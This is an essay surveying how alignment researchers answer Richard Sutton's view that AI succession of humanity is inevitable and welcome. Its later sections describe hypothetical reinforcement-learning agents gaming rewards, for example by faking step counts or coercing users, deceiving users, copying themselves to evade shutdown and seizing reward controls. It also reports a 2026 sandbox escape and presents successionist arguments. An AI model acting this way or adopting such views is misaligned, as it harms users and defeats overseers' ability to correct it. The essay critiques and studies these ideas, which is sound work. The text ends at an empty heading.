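# How alignment researchers have answered Richard Sutton on AI succession

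## What Sutton argues about AI succession

Richard Sutton, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn by trial and error. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and his essay "The Bitter Lesson" has influenced how many researchers think about their work, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from experience as they run instead of from large stores of data.

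Sutton also believes that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over from humanity as it now exists, and that people should welcome this. He knows the technology well and is working on the kind of agent he expects to take over. His critics include researchers in alignment, the effort to give an AI the goals its makers intend or a concern for human welfare, and writers on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Some of them answer Sutton by name, while others argue against the broader school of thought he belongs to.

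### Succession and successionism

Succession, in this debate, means the passing of power over the future from present-day humans to AIs or AI-augmented humans, whether or not humans survive it. Successionism is the view that such a succession is good, or that people should welcome it, so someone who expects succession but dreads it is not a successionist. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gave the view its name.

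Successionists can want different things. Control successionism concerns who makes decisions. A mild version holds only that AI will make new kinds of government possible, since a provably incorruptible AI might do jobs that no one would trust to a human bureaucracy. The strong version holds that humans should give up control of the world, and perhaps of their own lives, to AIs acting of their own volition. Experiential successionism concerns whose experience gives the world its moral worth. Its adherents think that a universe with AIs but no humans or other organic life could be good, possibly better than any human future. A person could accept AI rule over a thriving human population and still regard that population's disappearance as a catastrophe.

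### What kind of agent would succeed us

Sutton's picture of the successors comes from reinforcement learning. He explained some of its terms in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. A reinforcement learning agent experiences a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and for Sutton, intelligence is changing the actions to get more reward. The reward function is the rule, written in code, that turns what happens into the score the agent learns to raise. Sutton told Patel that this rule is "arbitrary". For a chess program it might be winning the game, and for a squirrel it might involve getting nuts. He would like to add a component for coming to understand one's surroundings better.

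Reward often comes late, so the agent also needs a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, which it uses to judge plans before acting on them. In chess, for example, the result comes only at the end of the game, but when the agent captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning goes up, and the rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. Sutton tells Patel that the agent also has perception, a policy that picks an action for each situation, and a model of the world that predicts what each action will bring about.

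Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". He does not consider large language models intelligent in the full sense because he thinks they mimic people and have no goals of their own. By this definition, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, is extraordinarily good at achieving its goals. Those goals depend on the reward function and on what the agent learns from it, and the definition does not limit what they could be.

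### The four-step argument

Sutton gave Patel his case for the inevitability of succession in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

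From these he concludes that succession, to AIs or to augmented humans, is "sort of inevitable".

The opening claim about disunity matters to the argument because anyone who could speak for all of humanity might call off the research. Sutton was more explicit about this in *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from ten years earlier. He wrote of economic incentives "pushing inexorably" towards human and superhuman AI, and thought it unlikely that anyone could forbid or control the development, because there is "too much value, too many independent actors".

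In the same slides, Sutton gave reasons for the two steps about research. If people are biological machines, he argued, then someone will eventually reverse-engineer them. Engineers should then be able to improve on the design, because they have materials that evolution never had, can try things much faster, and can make large changes. Evolution proceeds by small changes, so it can get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even when a very different design would be much better.

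Sutton says least about the final step of his argument, that power goes to the most intelligent. McCarthy's definition of intelligence lends this step some support, since an agent that excels at achieving goals should be good at acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. But Sutton did not tell Patel how or when power would pass. His claim allows for trade, voluntary delegation or force.

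Sutton counts augmented humans as successors too, so his conclusion is broader than the phrase "AI takeover" suggests. In a 2022 keynote, summarized in Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), he described the field's goal as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. He also told Patel that the possible successions include bad outcomes as well as good ones. Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, and his objections were about how comfortable anyone should be with the result.

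Sutton's confidence seems to have grown. In the older slides he said human-level AI was very probable eventually, "say 90%", provided that humanity does not destroy itself first. He put the chance of its arrival at 25 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2040. By 2025 he was calling all four steps "clear and sure to happen". On 11 September of that year he presented them at a conference in Shanghai as four tenets of realistic forecasting about AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). A decade of rapid progress is a good reason to consider the steps about research more likely, but it has much less bearing on who will hold power once the research has succeeded.

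### Why Sutton welcomes it

None of this yet gives anyone a reason to be pleased. Sutton has several, and he keeps them fairly separate from the four steps.

One is scientific. Sutton told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that AI would mean they had finally succeeded. In the abstract of *The Future of AI*, a talk at the University of British Columbia, Sutton (2016) called understanding intelligence and how to build it into machines the most important discovery "of our age, perhaps of any age". His earlier slides placed it alongside the discovery of the structure of DNA, Darwin's account of evolution and the splitting of the atom, and noted that splitting the atom led to bombs as well as power stations.

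Sutton's broadest argument takes the standpoint of the universe rather than of humans. He says history has four great stages from this standpoint. Dust formed stars, stars made planets where life could arise, and life is now giving rise to designed entities.

Sutton contrasts replication with design. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which means they make copies of themselves without understanding what they copy. Parents can produce a new intelligent being without knowing how intelligence works. A designer who understands intelligence can change it deliberately, and much faster than evolution could. AIs would then design further AIs, and replication might no longer play any part. Sutton thinks humanity should be proud of having started this process.

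Sutton's sequence is chronological, and a later stage need not be better than an earlier one. Pride in the fourth stage requires a further belief about what makes a universe worth having, which Sutton does not spell out. His claim that people will understand designed minds is an expectation about future AIs. In the same interview, he complained that today's large language models are so complex, and their training so uncontrolled, that they are a poor way to do science.

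Sutton also told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their children. They can say that AIs "are our offspring", take pride in them and celebrate their achievements, or they can say that AIs are alien and be horrified. He admitted that he found this odd, because people feel so strongly about it that it hardly seems like a choice. He claims here only that nothing prevents people from seeing AIs as humanity's children, not that AIs in fact are.

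Sutton's low opinion of the present arrangement makes the choice easier for him. He pointed out that most people have no say over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states. He said humanity "has not had a super good track record", although it may be the best thing there has been so far, and he considers the current situation "pretty bad". He acknowledged that a person who thought things were going well would have more to lose from change.

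Sutton's last reason is political. At a lecture in Singapore in June 2025, he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that such control would stifle cooperation, which he regards as the source of everything good. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reported his fear that central authorities would abuse their power and turn authoritarian, or slow everything down. He prefers decentralized cooperation, in which many parties with different aims, including AIs, find ways to get along and no one sets a common purpose for all of them. He thinks AIs, like people, will cooperate if they grow up in a world where cooperation is rational, so the right course is to change that world and leave the AIs alone.

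In the four steps, Sutton treats the lack of a central authority as a fact about the world that makes AI very hard to stop, and in his politics he argues for defending decentralization. If people took his political advice, the first premise of his prediction would be more likely to hold.

### From Puerto Rico to Shanghai

Sutton was making his main points long before the current wave of AI. On 3 January 2015 he gave a talk at a conference in San Juan, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) documents. The participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Nick Bostrom, all prominent in the study of AI risk. Sutton told this audience that the hard problem was sharing power, and one of his slides reads "Many here are trying to make slavery work". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would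 stop if not for coercion, and warned that people who make superintelligent slaves will have "super-intelligent adversaries".

Sutton's alternative was to accept that AIs would not all be under human control, and that they would compete and cooperate with humans much as other people do, "except with greater diversity and asymmetries". He argued that societies would need legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make this turn out well, and that conventional humans would inevitably matter less. He advised his listeners first to lose their sense of entitlement, then to include AIs in their circle of empathy.

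This is a fairly cautious form of control successionism, in which humans still exist and still bargain. Other remarks go further. In Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, which introduces his magazine article on AI risk, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that Sutton asked an audience in 2015 to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. Sutton then asked, "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent ..." The question does not appear in the San Juan slides. Lovely also quotes Sutton's July 2023 talk in Shanghai, in which Sutton said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Together, these remarks come close to experiential successionism, since they treat a future without humans as tolerable.

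Sutton spoke more gently at a conference in Toronto the same year. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton questioned whether the goals of AIs should always mirror human goals, called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, though he excluded systems such as self-driving cars. He again spoke of AIs as possible "successors" whose rise humans should not resist. Yet the panel agreed that technological history has had unforeseen downturns and that culture and individual decisions can affect its course, which fits poorly with the idea that succession is inevitable.

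By 2025 Sutton's emphasis had moved from slavery to central control, and his tone was often more optimistic. In Singapore he said he expected the creation of superintelligent agents to take several decades and to be an "unalloyed good". Three months later he told Patel that there could be bad outcomes as well as good ones. These two views are hard to reconcile fully, and he presented the four-step argument with the second, more careful one.

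### Prediction and evaluation

Sutton sometimes combines his prediction that AI will succeed humanity with his claim that we should welcome it. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, he wrote that one can see AI as the universe's next great advance, and an inevitable one, "in which case it should be embraced". But inevitability alone isn't a reason to embrace something. People regard their own deaths as inevitable, and most would still put them off if they could. Sutton also needs a reason to think that succession is good, or at least that resisting it would be worse, and for that he has to return to his arguments about the stages of the universe, AI as humanity's offspring, humanity's record and the dangers of central control.

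Sutton's forecast of AI succession and his case for welcoming it are therefore open to different objections. An opponent of the forecast might look for ways governments could agree to stop, or deny that power always goes to the most intelligent. Someone who accepts all four steps, as Patel did, can still ask whether the AIs that gain power would care about anything worth caring about, and whether the people building them have any right to decide for everyone else.

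## Is succession inevitable, and who may choose it?

If all four of Sutton's steps are true, AIs or augmented humans will one day hold most of the power, but the steps don't establish what they will do with it. To conclude that people should welcome succession, Sutton needs to add a premise, either that the new rulers are likely to do good things or that humans have no right to object even if they don't.

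Patel illustrated this gap with an example from Russia. Someone living under the tsar might have agreed that he was governing badly and that the country needed change. But the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution both brought change, and a sensible person would have wanted to know which kind was being proposed.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, gives two more examples in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Europeans who came to the Americas could have profited by trading with the people already living there, but they profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Working adults today could gang up on their pets and their frail, retired parents, but they don't because they like having them around. One side has overwhelming power in both cases, and the results differ because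 the powerful want different things. Byrnes argues on technical grounds that nobody yet knows how to give a reinforcement learning agent the kinder motive.

### Which steps the critics accept

Byrnes mostly agrees with Sutton about where the technology is going. He expects machines that are far more competent, faster and more numerous than humans, and able to run the world by themselves. He does not know how long this will take, but he thinks they are coming "sooner or later", and he agrees with Sutton that large language models will not be central to them. He thus in effect accepts the second and third steps. Mowshowitz and other critics who worry about superintelligence also take the prospect seriously, which is why they are alarmed that Sutton welcomes it.

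Byrnes mostly accepts the fourth step too. He thinks such AIs certainly could kill people and take their property if they wanted to work together to do it. But Sutton claims that the most intelligent will gain power, and that requires more than the ability to take it. For example, retired parents keep their savings even though their children could overpower them. Sutton might reply that only some AIs need to seek power, since over time those that seek it will end up with more than those that don't. This is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on what AIs want and on whether anyone restrains those that seek power.

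The first step of Sutton's argument is the most vulnerable. No organization speaks for humanity today, but Sutton must assume that this will remain true until someone builds superintelligence, and that disagreement about how to run the world will prevent agreement about AI in particular. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although they agreed on very little else. An AI treaty would probably be harder to enforce, because a training run is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, which instruments can detect from far away.

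Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, objected to this step in his 2025 commentary on the Patel interview. He welcomed Sutton's repeated point that AI-dominated futures can be good or bad, and that people should deliberately steer toward the good ones. But he denied that AI dominance is the only option, or that people should accept that humans will never be able to coordinate. He wrote only a few sentences about this, because Sutton's claims about language models interested him more, and he did not describe how the coordination would work.

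Sutton calls succession inevitable, so a real possibility of coordination may be enough to defeat the claim, even if failure is more likely. Expecting coordination to fail can also make failure more likely. *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an interview published by Labenz, opens with the remark that a major barrier to coordination is "people assuming they can't coordinate and therefore not trying". Coordination has its own dangers, though. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz weighs the risks of a world with one dominant AI power against those of a world with many. Sutton, who fears central control, addresses only the first set of risks.

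### Byrnes's third option

Five months before the Patel interview, Byrnes had criticized a talk by Sutton for what he called an "outrageously false dichotomy". Sutton seemed to imagine that humanity faces a single choice between building superintelligence as fast as possible, which may well lead to human extinction, and never building it, which would require a permanent, worldwide totalitarian dictatorship.

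Byrnes thought that seeing only these two options might explain how Sutton could describe human extinction as a likely part of the future he hopes for, yet deny that he was arguing for it. Someone who saw no other option could think extinction would be bad and still prefer to take the risk. Byrnes therefore considers Sutton mistaken, but does not think he wants people dead.

This reading fits the Singapore lecture, in which Sutton treated many calls for safety as calls for central control. It fits the 2015 slides less well, because in them Sutton had already proposed a third option, laws and institutions for sharing power with AIs regardless of what the AIs want. Byrnes's third option is for developers to find a way to make AIs care about human welfare. He asks developers to begin by writing down a proposed reward function and thinking through what an agent would do to maximize it.

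Byrnes concedes that a good technical plan would not be enough. Developers could ignore it or carry it out badly, and competition could push them to cut corners. If one careless company can cause a disaster, something has to make every company careful, so his option also depends on coordination.

### Coordination in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI labs agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They consider this a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They also value competition, partly because it helps prevent concentration of power, so they share some of Sutton's worry about central control.

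Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

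This is the kind of middle course that Byrnes accused Sutton of overlooking. It would neither ban superintelligence forever nor let labs race to build it. It would also limit the gap in ability between AIs and people, which is Sutton's reason, in his fourth step, for expecting power to change hands. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI, which is closer to accepting Sutton's third step than to rejecting it.

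OpenAI's conduct supports both sides. In September an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it during training. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its strongest models, according to the company's account, which Constantin reports. So a leading developer can stop for a while without a world government forcing it to. But the company also said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and if being careful makes a lab fall behind, the lab has a reason to be careful less often.

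Governments have also made some progress. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, but seven weeks later it hosted a meeting that produced its own declaration, published by the Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

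The developers who signed promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments and companies also committed to sharing information about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Japan, Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Press reports the day after the meeting listed six countries and ten companies.

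The declaration is not binding, and much of its wording is loose. For example, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and an agreement without the two leading AI powers cannot stop anyone from building superintelligence.

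Sutton's first step therefore still describes the world fairly well. But the signatories agreed on shutdown mechanisms without first agreeing on how to run the world, and Altman and Brockman's proposal would not require such agreement either. Mowshowitz's claim that coordination is possible has more support after the events of late 2026 than it had in 2025. Those events offer much less support for the idea that coordination will be strong enough, or come soon enough, to prevent succession. Succession may be likely on present trends, but "inevitable" is too strong a word.

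### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) offers a psychological explanation for why people would prefer to believe that succession is inevitable and good. He writes about successionism in general and quotes Sutton only once, as an example of someone who compares AIs to children.

Kulveit, an alignment researcher, starts from a discomfort he thinks is common among AI developers. Most know the basic argument that much more powerful minds might escape human control, yet they are working to build such minds. This is hard to live with because almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of catastrophe and a wish not to end up on the wrong side of history make it worse. People have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, and the arguments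 about AI risk conflict with that.

Kulveit predicts that ideas which relieve this tension will spread whether or not they are true. Successionism relieves it very well because it lets people building AI believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. He expects its appeal to be strongest close to the arrival of human-level AI and among people close to its development. He also mentions more common ways of easing the discomfort, such as believing that it's better for the good guys to build AI first.

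He adds some direct counterarguments in an appendix. One is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable, then act as though they had established the bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good.

In his conversation with Patel, Sutton granted that succession could turn out badly, then encouraged people to think positively about it and be proud. But his reasons for pride would apply just as well to a terrible succession. A cruel AI would still be a designed entity, and building it would still show that people had understood intelligence. One of Kulveit's readers worried that Kulveit had conceded too much by granting even the modest claim that some future humanity might want succession, since the same could be said of almost anything.

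Kulveit is also suspicious of anyone who claims to understand the "arc of history", because every genocidal ideology has made such a claim. Sutton makes one too, with his four stages of the universe. One danger of this way of thinking is that people who believe history has already settled the outcome have less reason to ask who will be hurt, or to try to prevent the harm. The comparison doesn't refute Sutton, however, since a theory of history can be true even if murderers have held similar ones, and he has called for cooperation rather than violence.

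Several readers objected to the main thesis. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought it bad form to analyze opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and said one could write a very similar essay about belief in AI safety. Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that AI risk appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight. A third doubted that successionists are soothing a fear, because many of them trust in progress and have never seriously considered the downside.

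Kulveit answered that ethics and long-range forecasting are hard enough that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so they tend to adopt the ones that suit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. He also agreed that the spread of belief in AI risk is a strange and interesting case.

Kulveit's readers are right that explaining why a belief spreads does not show it to be false. The explanation can still be a reason to give less weight to the belief's popularity among AI developers, but Kulveit's evidence is weak even for that purpose. He illustrates his account with quotations from well-known successionists and does not compare how common the belief is among people who build AI and people who don't. The account could fit Sutton, who builds AI, but it does not weaken his four steps or his reasons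 for pride.

### Who may decide for everyone

If people can still influence whether succession happens, somebody has to decide whether it should. Altman and Brockman think society must choose how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In practice, a few companies are making many of the important decisions.

Kulveit argues that successionists have no legitimate way to get what they want. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would mainly have to use force or trickery, and neither would make succession right. He adds that people alive now have no right to make extinction-level decisions for everyone who might come later, or to betray the ancestors who struggled and sacrificed to get humanity this far.

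A reader who favors a union of humans and AIs thought this was too strong, since a succession need not wipe anyone out. The objection has some force, because Kulveit's argument works best against experiential successionism, the view that a world without humans could be good. People might instead survive but gradually and willingly hand over control, as firms and governments delegate one task after another. Even then, agreeing to each small step would not mean they had agreed to the eventual outcome.

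Consent would also mean little if AIs had manipulated people into giving it. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. A more capable system could presumably persuade more people without having a better moral case. Sutton says change should be voluntary, though he warns humans against feeling entitled to the future.

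Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, has a more personal objection. Her essay addresses successionism in general and is aimed partly at her own colleagues, because she thinks many people in AI safety would accept the replacement of humanity by a sufficiently good AI. Some of them are utilitarians, who judge an outcome by how much welfare it contains. She admits it would be hard to justify a theory of value in which only biological humans count. But she prefers her own kind, a preference she attributes to biology. She would not sterilize or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

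She could understand someone who thought human extinction was inevitable and took comfort in the survival of AIs. She objects to the further claim that people should choose extinction and be happy about it.

Panickssery would accept very gradual human improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, with no moment at which one group replaced another. Chimpanzees evolving into humans would meet this standard. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over. She might even accept a very fast simulation of her family's future evolution if it were accurate and everyone in it lived a full life. She is less sure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each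 step.

One of her readers reported an inborn desire to hurt opponents, which they worked hard to suppress, and concluded that a preference isn't justified just because it is inborn. That is correct, but it doesn't show that preferring one's own kind is wrong. Another reader replied that people can keep some inborn preferences without sacrificing their other goals. The first answered that preferring one's own kind does require such a sacrifice, because a world with no room for sentient AIs might contain less joy and less variety of thought. A third reader thought that a preference about what should ultimately happen needs no justification, and that AIs can't be wronged by never being created.

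The reader with the inborn desire to hurt opponents also thought people might come to love a successor, perhaps more than they love other humans. But before accepting one, this reader would want to meet it and feel the same joy as when watching a child play and learn. Sutton suggests that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring. This reader's condition is much more demanding, because the AIs would have to earn that acceptance.

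One reader suggested a bargain in which people with ordinary attachments would keep everything within a billion light years, and those who wanted to fill the universe with as much value as possible would get the rest. Another reader replied that most people would not want to risk everything they care about to give someone else a small chance at utopia.

Requiring consent is also a problem for opponents of succession, because people today already make choices that bind future people, who cannot agree to them. One reader gave the example of a strict religious community that raises its children under rules they never chose. A generation that banned superintelligence forever would be deciding for all its descendants, some of whom might have wanted it. Panickssery's rule that each generation should endorse the next has a similar problem. One reader had changed between 2010 and 2025 in ways that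 would have horrified their younger self, and was glad of it. Requiring approval beforehand would rule out some changes that people would later welcome. But approval afterwards is weak evidence that a change was good, since an AI could change people until they approved.

The stronger case against choosing succession now is that nobody could reverse human extinction, whereas if people wait, their descendants can still choose succession. Kulveit thinks humans could still become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that any decision to hand over power should wait until they have.

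The reader who favors a union of humans and AIs doubted that there is time, because AI is improving far faster than human biology and the world still has plenty of conflict eight decades after the United Nations was founded. A long pause would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers such as nuclear war. Another reader argued that humans will probably destroy themselves even without AI, so it would be better to build a powerful AI that could survive them. That reader gave no evidence that self-destruction is so likely, and the argument works only if the AI would have something worth surviving for.

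## Would what we value survive?

If power passes to AIs, whether what people care about survives will depend largely on what those AIs want. Sutton and David Silver, a fellow reinforcement learning researcher who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, discuss how to shape what AIs want in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience, and they sketch a way for people to steer such agents. Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks the sketch would produce something like a human sociopath, an agent that cooperates as long as doing so benefits it and doesn't care whether people live or die.

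### A reward built from measurements

Developers often train language models on scores that human raters give to answers before anyone has tried them out. Silver and Sutton think this prevents an agent from discovering strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what actually happened. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake, rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Other examples are exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels.

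A general assistant needs more than one such signal, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the system would use this feedback to adjust the combination. Meanwhile, the agent would learn to increase the number given by the current combination.

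Silver and Sutton argue that an agent is safer if its reward changes when people show concern. An agent told to make paperclips, for example, would have its reward changed before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect slow real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI can improve itself. But they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that AIs that learn less from humans may be harder to interpret.

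### Gaming the step counter

Byrnes first objects that an agent could get a high score in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, the agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker.

Byrnes gives no figures, but invented ones illustrate the incentive. Suppose the agent earns one point for every thousand steps, and the user walks 8,000 steps a day. Months of coaching might raise that to 12,000 steps, worth 12 points a day. A machine that shakes the tracker twice a second would log 172,800 steps a day, worth about 173 points, even if the user didn't walk at all.

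A programmer could cap the daily step count at 20,000, but the paint shaker would reach the cap in under three hours, and the record would look like that of an unusually active person. Adding heart rate to the formula would rule out the paint shaker, but the agent could still score well by threatening to kill the user unless they exercised. It could also drug the user to improve the sleep figures and, if satisfaction counts, pressure the user into giving good ratings. Silver suggested in a podcast that a system that understood people's distress signals would change course when its paperclips began to upset them. Byrnes answers that the system could also raise its score by forcing people to show less distress, or by altering them so that they did.

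An agent with a longer-term goal has more ways to pursue it. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish might steal money around the world in case it is useful, or bribe the examiner.

Byrnes offers these examples as a challenge. If someone writes down a reward function, he will explain how an agent could game it. The examples don't prove that every possible reward function fails. But Silver and Sutton have only a sketch, with no rule specific enough to pass his test, though they allow that other approaches may work.

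### When the agent's goals depart from the reward

Even a flawless reward function wouldn't guarantee the right goals. The agent judges its plans with its value function, whose estimates may be good in familiar situations but badly wrong in new ones. This is called goal misgeneralization, and an agent that is useful because it thinks of new plans will run into it often.

The agent usually corrects the mistake when it carries out a plan, gets less reward than it expected, and updates its value function. But if the plan involved the agent copying itself to another computer or rewriting its own reward function, the update may come too late.

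Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would feel rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. We admire this in a person, but a programmer who had written that person's reward function would see an agent defending its present goals against the rewards meant to shape them.

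Byrnes disagreed with a reader who thought that a sufficiently clever agent would always trace its reward to its source and want only the signal. He said that an agent rewarded whenever someone presses a red button will probably come to want the button pressed, and may not want to short the wire behind the wall to get the reward directly. People can likewise understand how cocaine works without wanting any. Such agents would be less strange than the reader supposed, but no safer, because an agent that wants the button pressed will want to control it.

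### Why switching it off stops working

Reinforcement learning researchers already deal with both problems. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent got a high score by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. When this happens, the programmers turn the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep working, and making money, for quite a while.

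Correcting the reward through user feedback stops working once an agent plans well enough to take the programmers into account. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects people to shut it down can hide its intentions and put copies of itself elsewhere. In the invented fitness example, if the user discovers the paint shaker after a day and has the reward fixed, the agent gains about 161 points more than it would from honest coaching. If it can hide the trick for a year, it gains almost 59,000 more. The user feedback that Silver and Sutton rely on therefore gives a capable agent a reason to deceive the user. Clumsy early attempts at deception might serve as a warning, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away the visible signs and think they had solved the problem.

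Byrnes compares such agents to slaves, who can make their owners rich until they revolt. Sutton used the same comparison in Puerto Rico in 2015 to argue against coercing AIs. But Byrnes is worried about the agent's goals, which releasing it from human control would not improve.

Silver and Sutton might reply that their system chooses its reward function intelligently. Byrnes tentatively reads their proposal as a small learning system inside the reward function. The user presses "good" or "bad", and the small system decides how much weight to give each of, say, a hundred measurements. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit", because a better method of choosing the weights doesn't help if every possible choice leads to dangerous behavior. That follows, but he has given only examples to support the claim that every choice is dangerous.

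Rewards that cover only the next hour might remove the motive to plan a takeover, and some of Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind have studied a related technique called MONA. But limiting rewards this way would give up the long-term planning that makes the agents attractive. Byrnes reluctantly agrees with Silver and Sutton that human-level AI probably needs long-term goals. He also thinks a reward function that would make an agent both capable and compassionate probably exists, but he doesn't think anyone has found it.

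### Would developers have to solve the problem anyway?

One reader of Byrnes's critique was more hopeful. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in games that leave almost no room for cheating. Most valuable work leaves more room for it. An agent rewarded for impressive-looking scientific papers may learn to write papers that impress people but are wrong, instead of becoming a great scientist. On this view, developers can't build extremely capable agents until they have learned to prevent this kind of cheating, called specification gaming, and by then they will have tools for alignment too.

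Byrnes replied that a crude method would get developers much of what they want. A developer could tell the agent to make a billion dollars, and press its reward button only once the money is in the bank and a careful check has found nothing wrong. The developer wouldn't need to understand the work, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would behave like an addict working for the next dose, and the arrangement would last until it could seize the button. He doubted that the method would produce good alignment research, because people have a poor record of telling sound arguments about alignment from merely convincing ones.

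One reader objected that waiting for people to check results would lose most of the value of automation. Waiting might slow developers down, but a company could still make a fortune with an agent it had to check once a year. Another reader thought the important question was when the fixes would fail. The worst case, in this reader's view, is that AIs can automate AI research before they can do trustworthy work on alignment. Byrnes's argument doesn't settle whether that will happen, because he describes a level of ability at which correction fails but cannot say how far away it is.

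### What children have and agents lack

Sutton suggests that people can think of AIs as their offspring. But human children are born with social drives as well as the capacity to learn. Byrnes thinks that in more than 95 percent of people, these innate drives make empathy, friendship and fitting in rewarding for their own sake.

Byrnes asks readers to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed standing in line for ice cream. Someone without social drives would learn only that standing there is a way to get ice cream. Most people would also feel a slight pull to do as Ahmed does, and a stronger one if they admired him. Parents can build on feelings like these, but they can't easily create them. Byrnes writes that psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others taught them to fake it better.

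Sutton thinks AIs will cooperate if they grow up in a world where cooperation is rational. But an agent that gains by cooperating in 95 percent of situations has no reason, from self-interest alone, to cooperate in the other 5 percent. Decent people often do so anyway because they care about the person they could cheat.

Programmers might be able to copy the human drives if they knew how the brain produces them, which is the main question Byrnes studies. Evolution produced them through trial and error over an immense number of lives, and a similar search using large AI systems would be extremely expensive. Until one of these approaches succeeds, an AI could be humanity's offspring in the sense that humans made it, but lack the traits that let parents trust their children with the future.

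### Language models and the evidence of 2026

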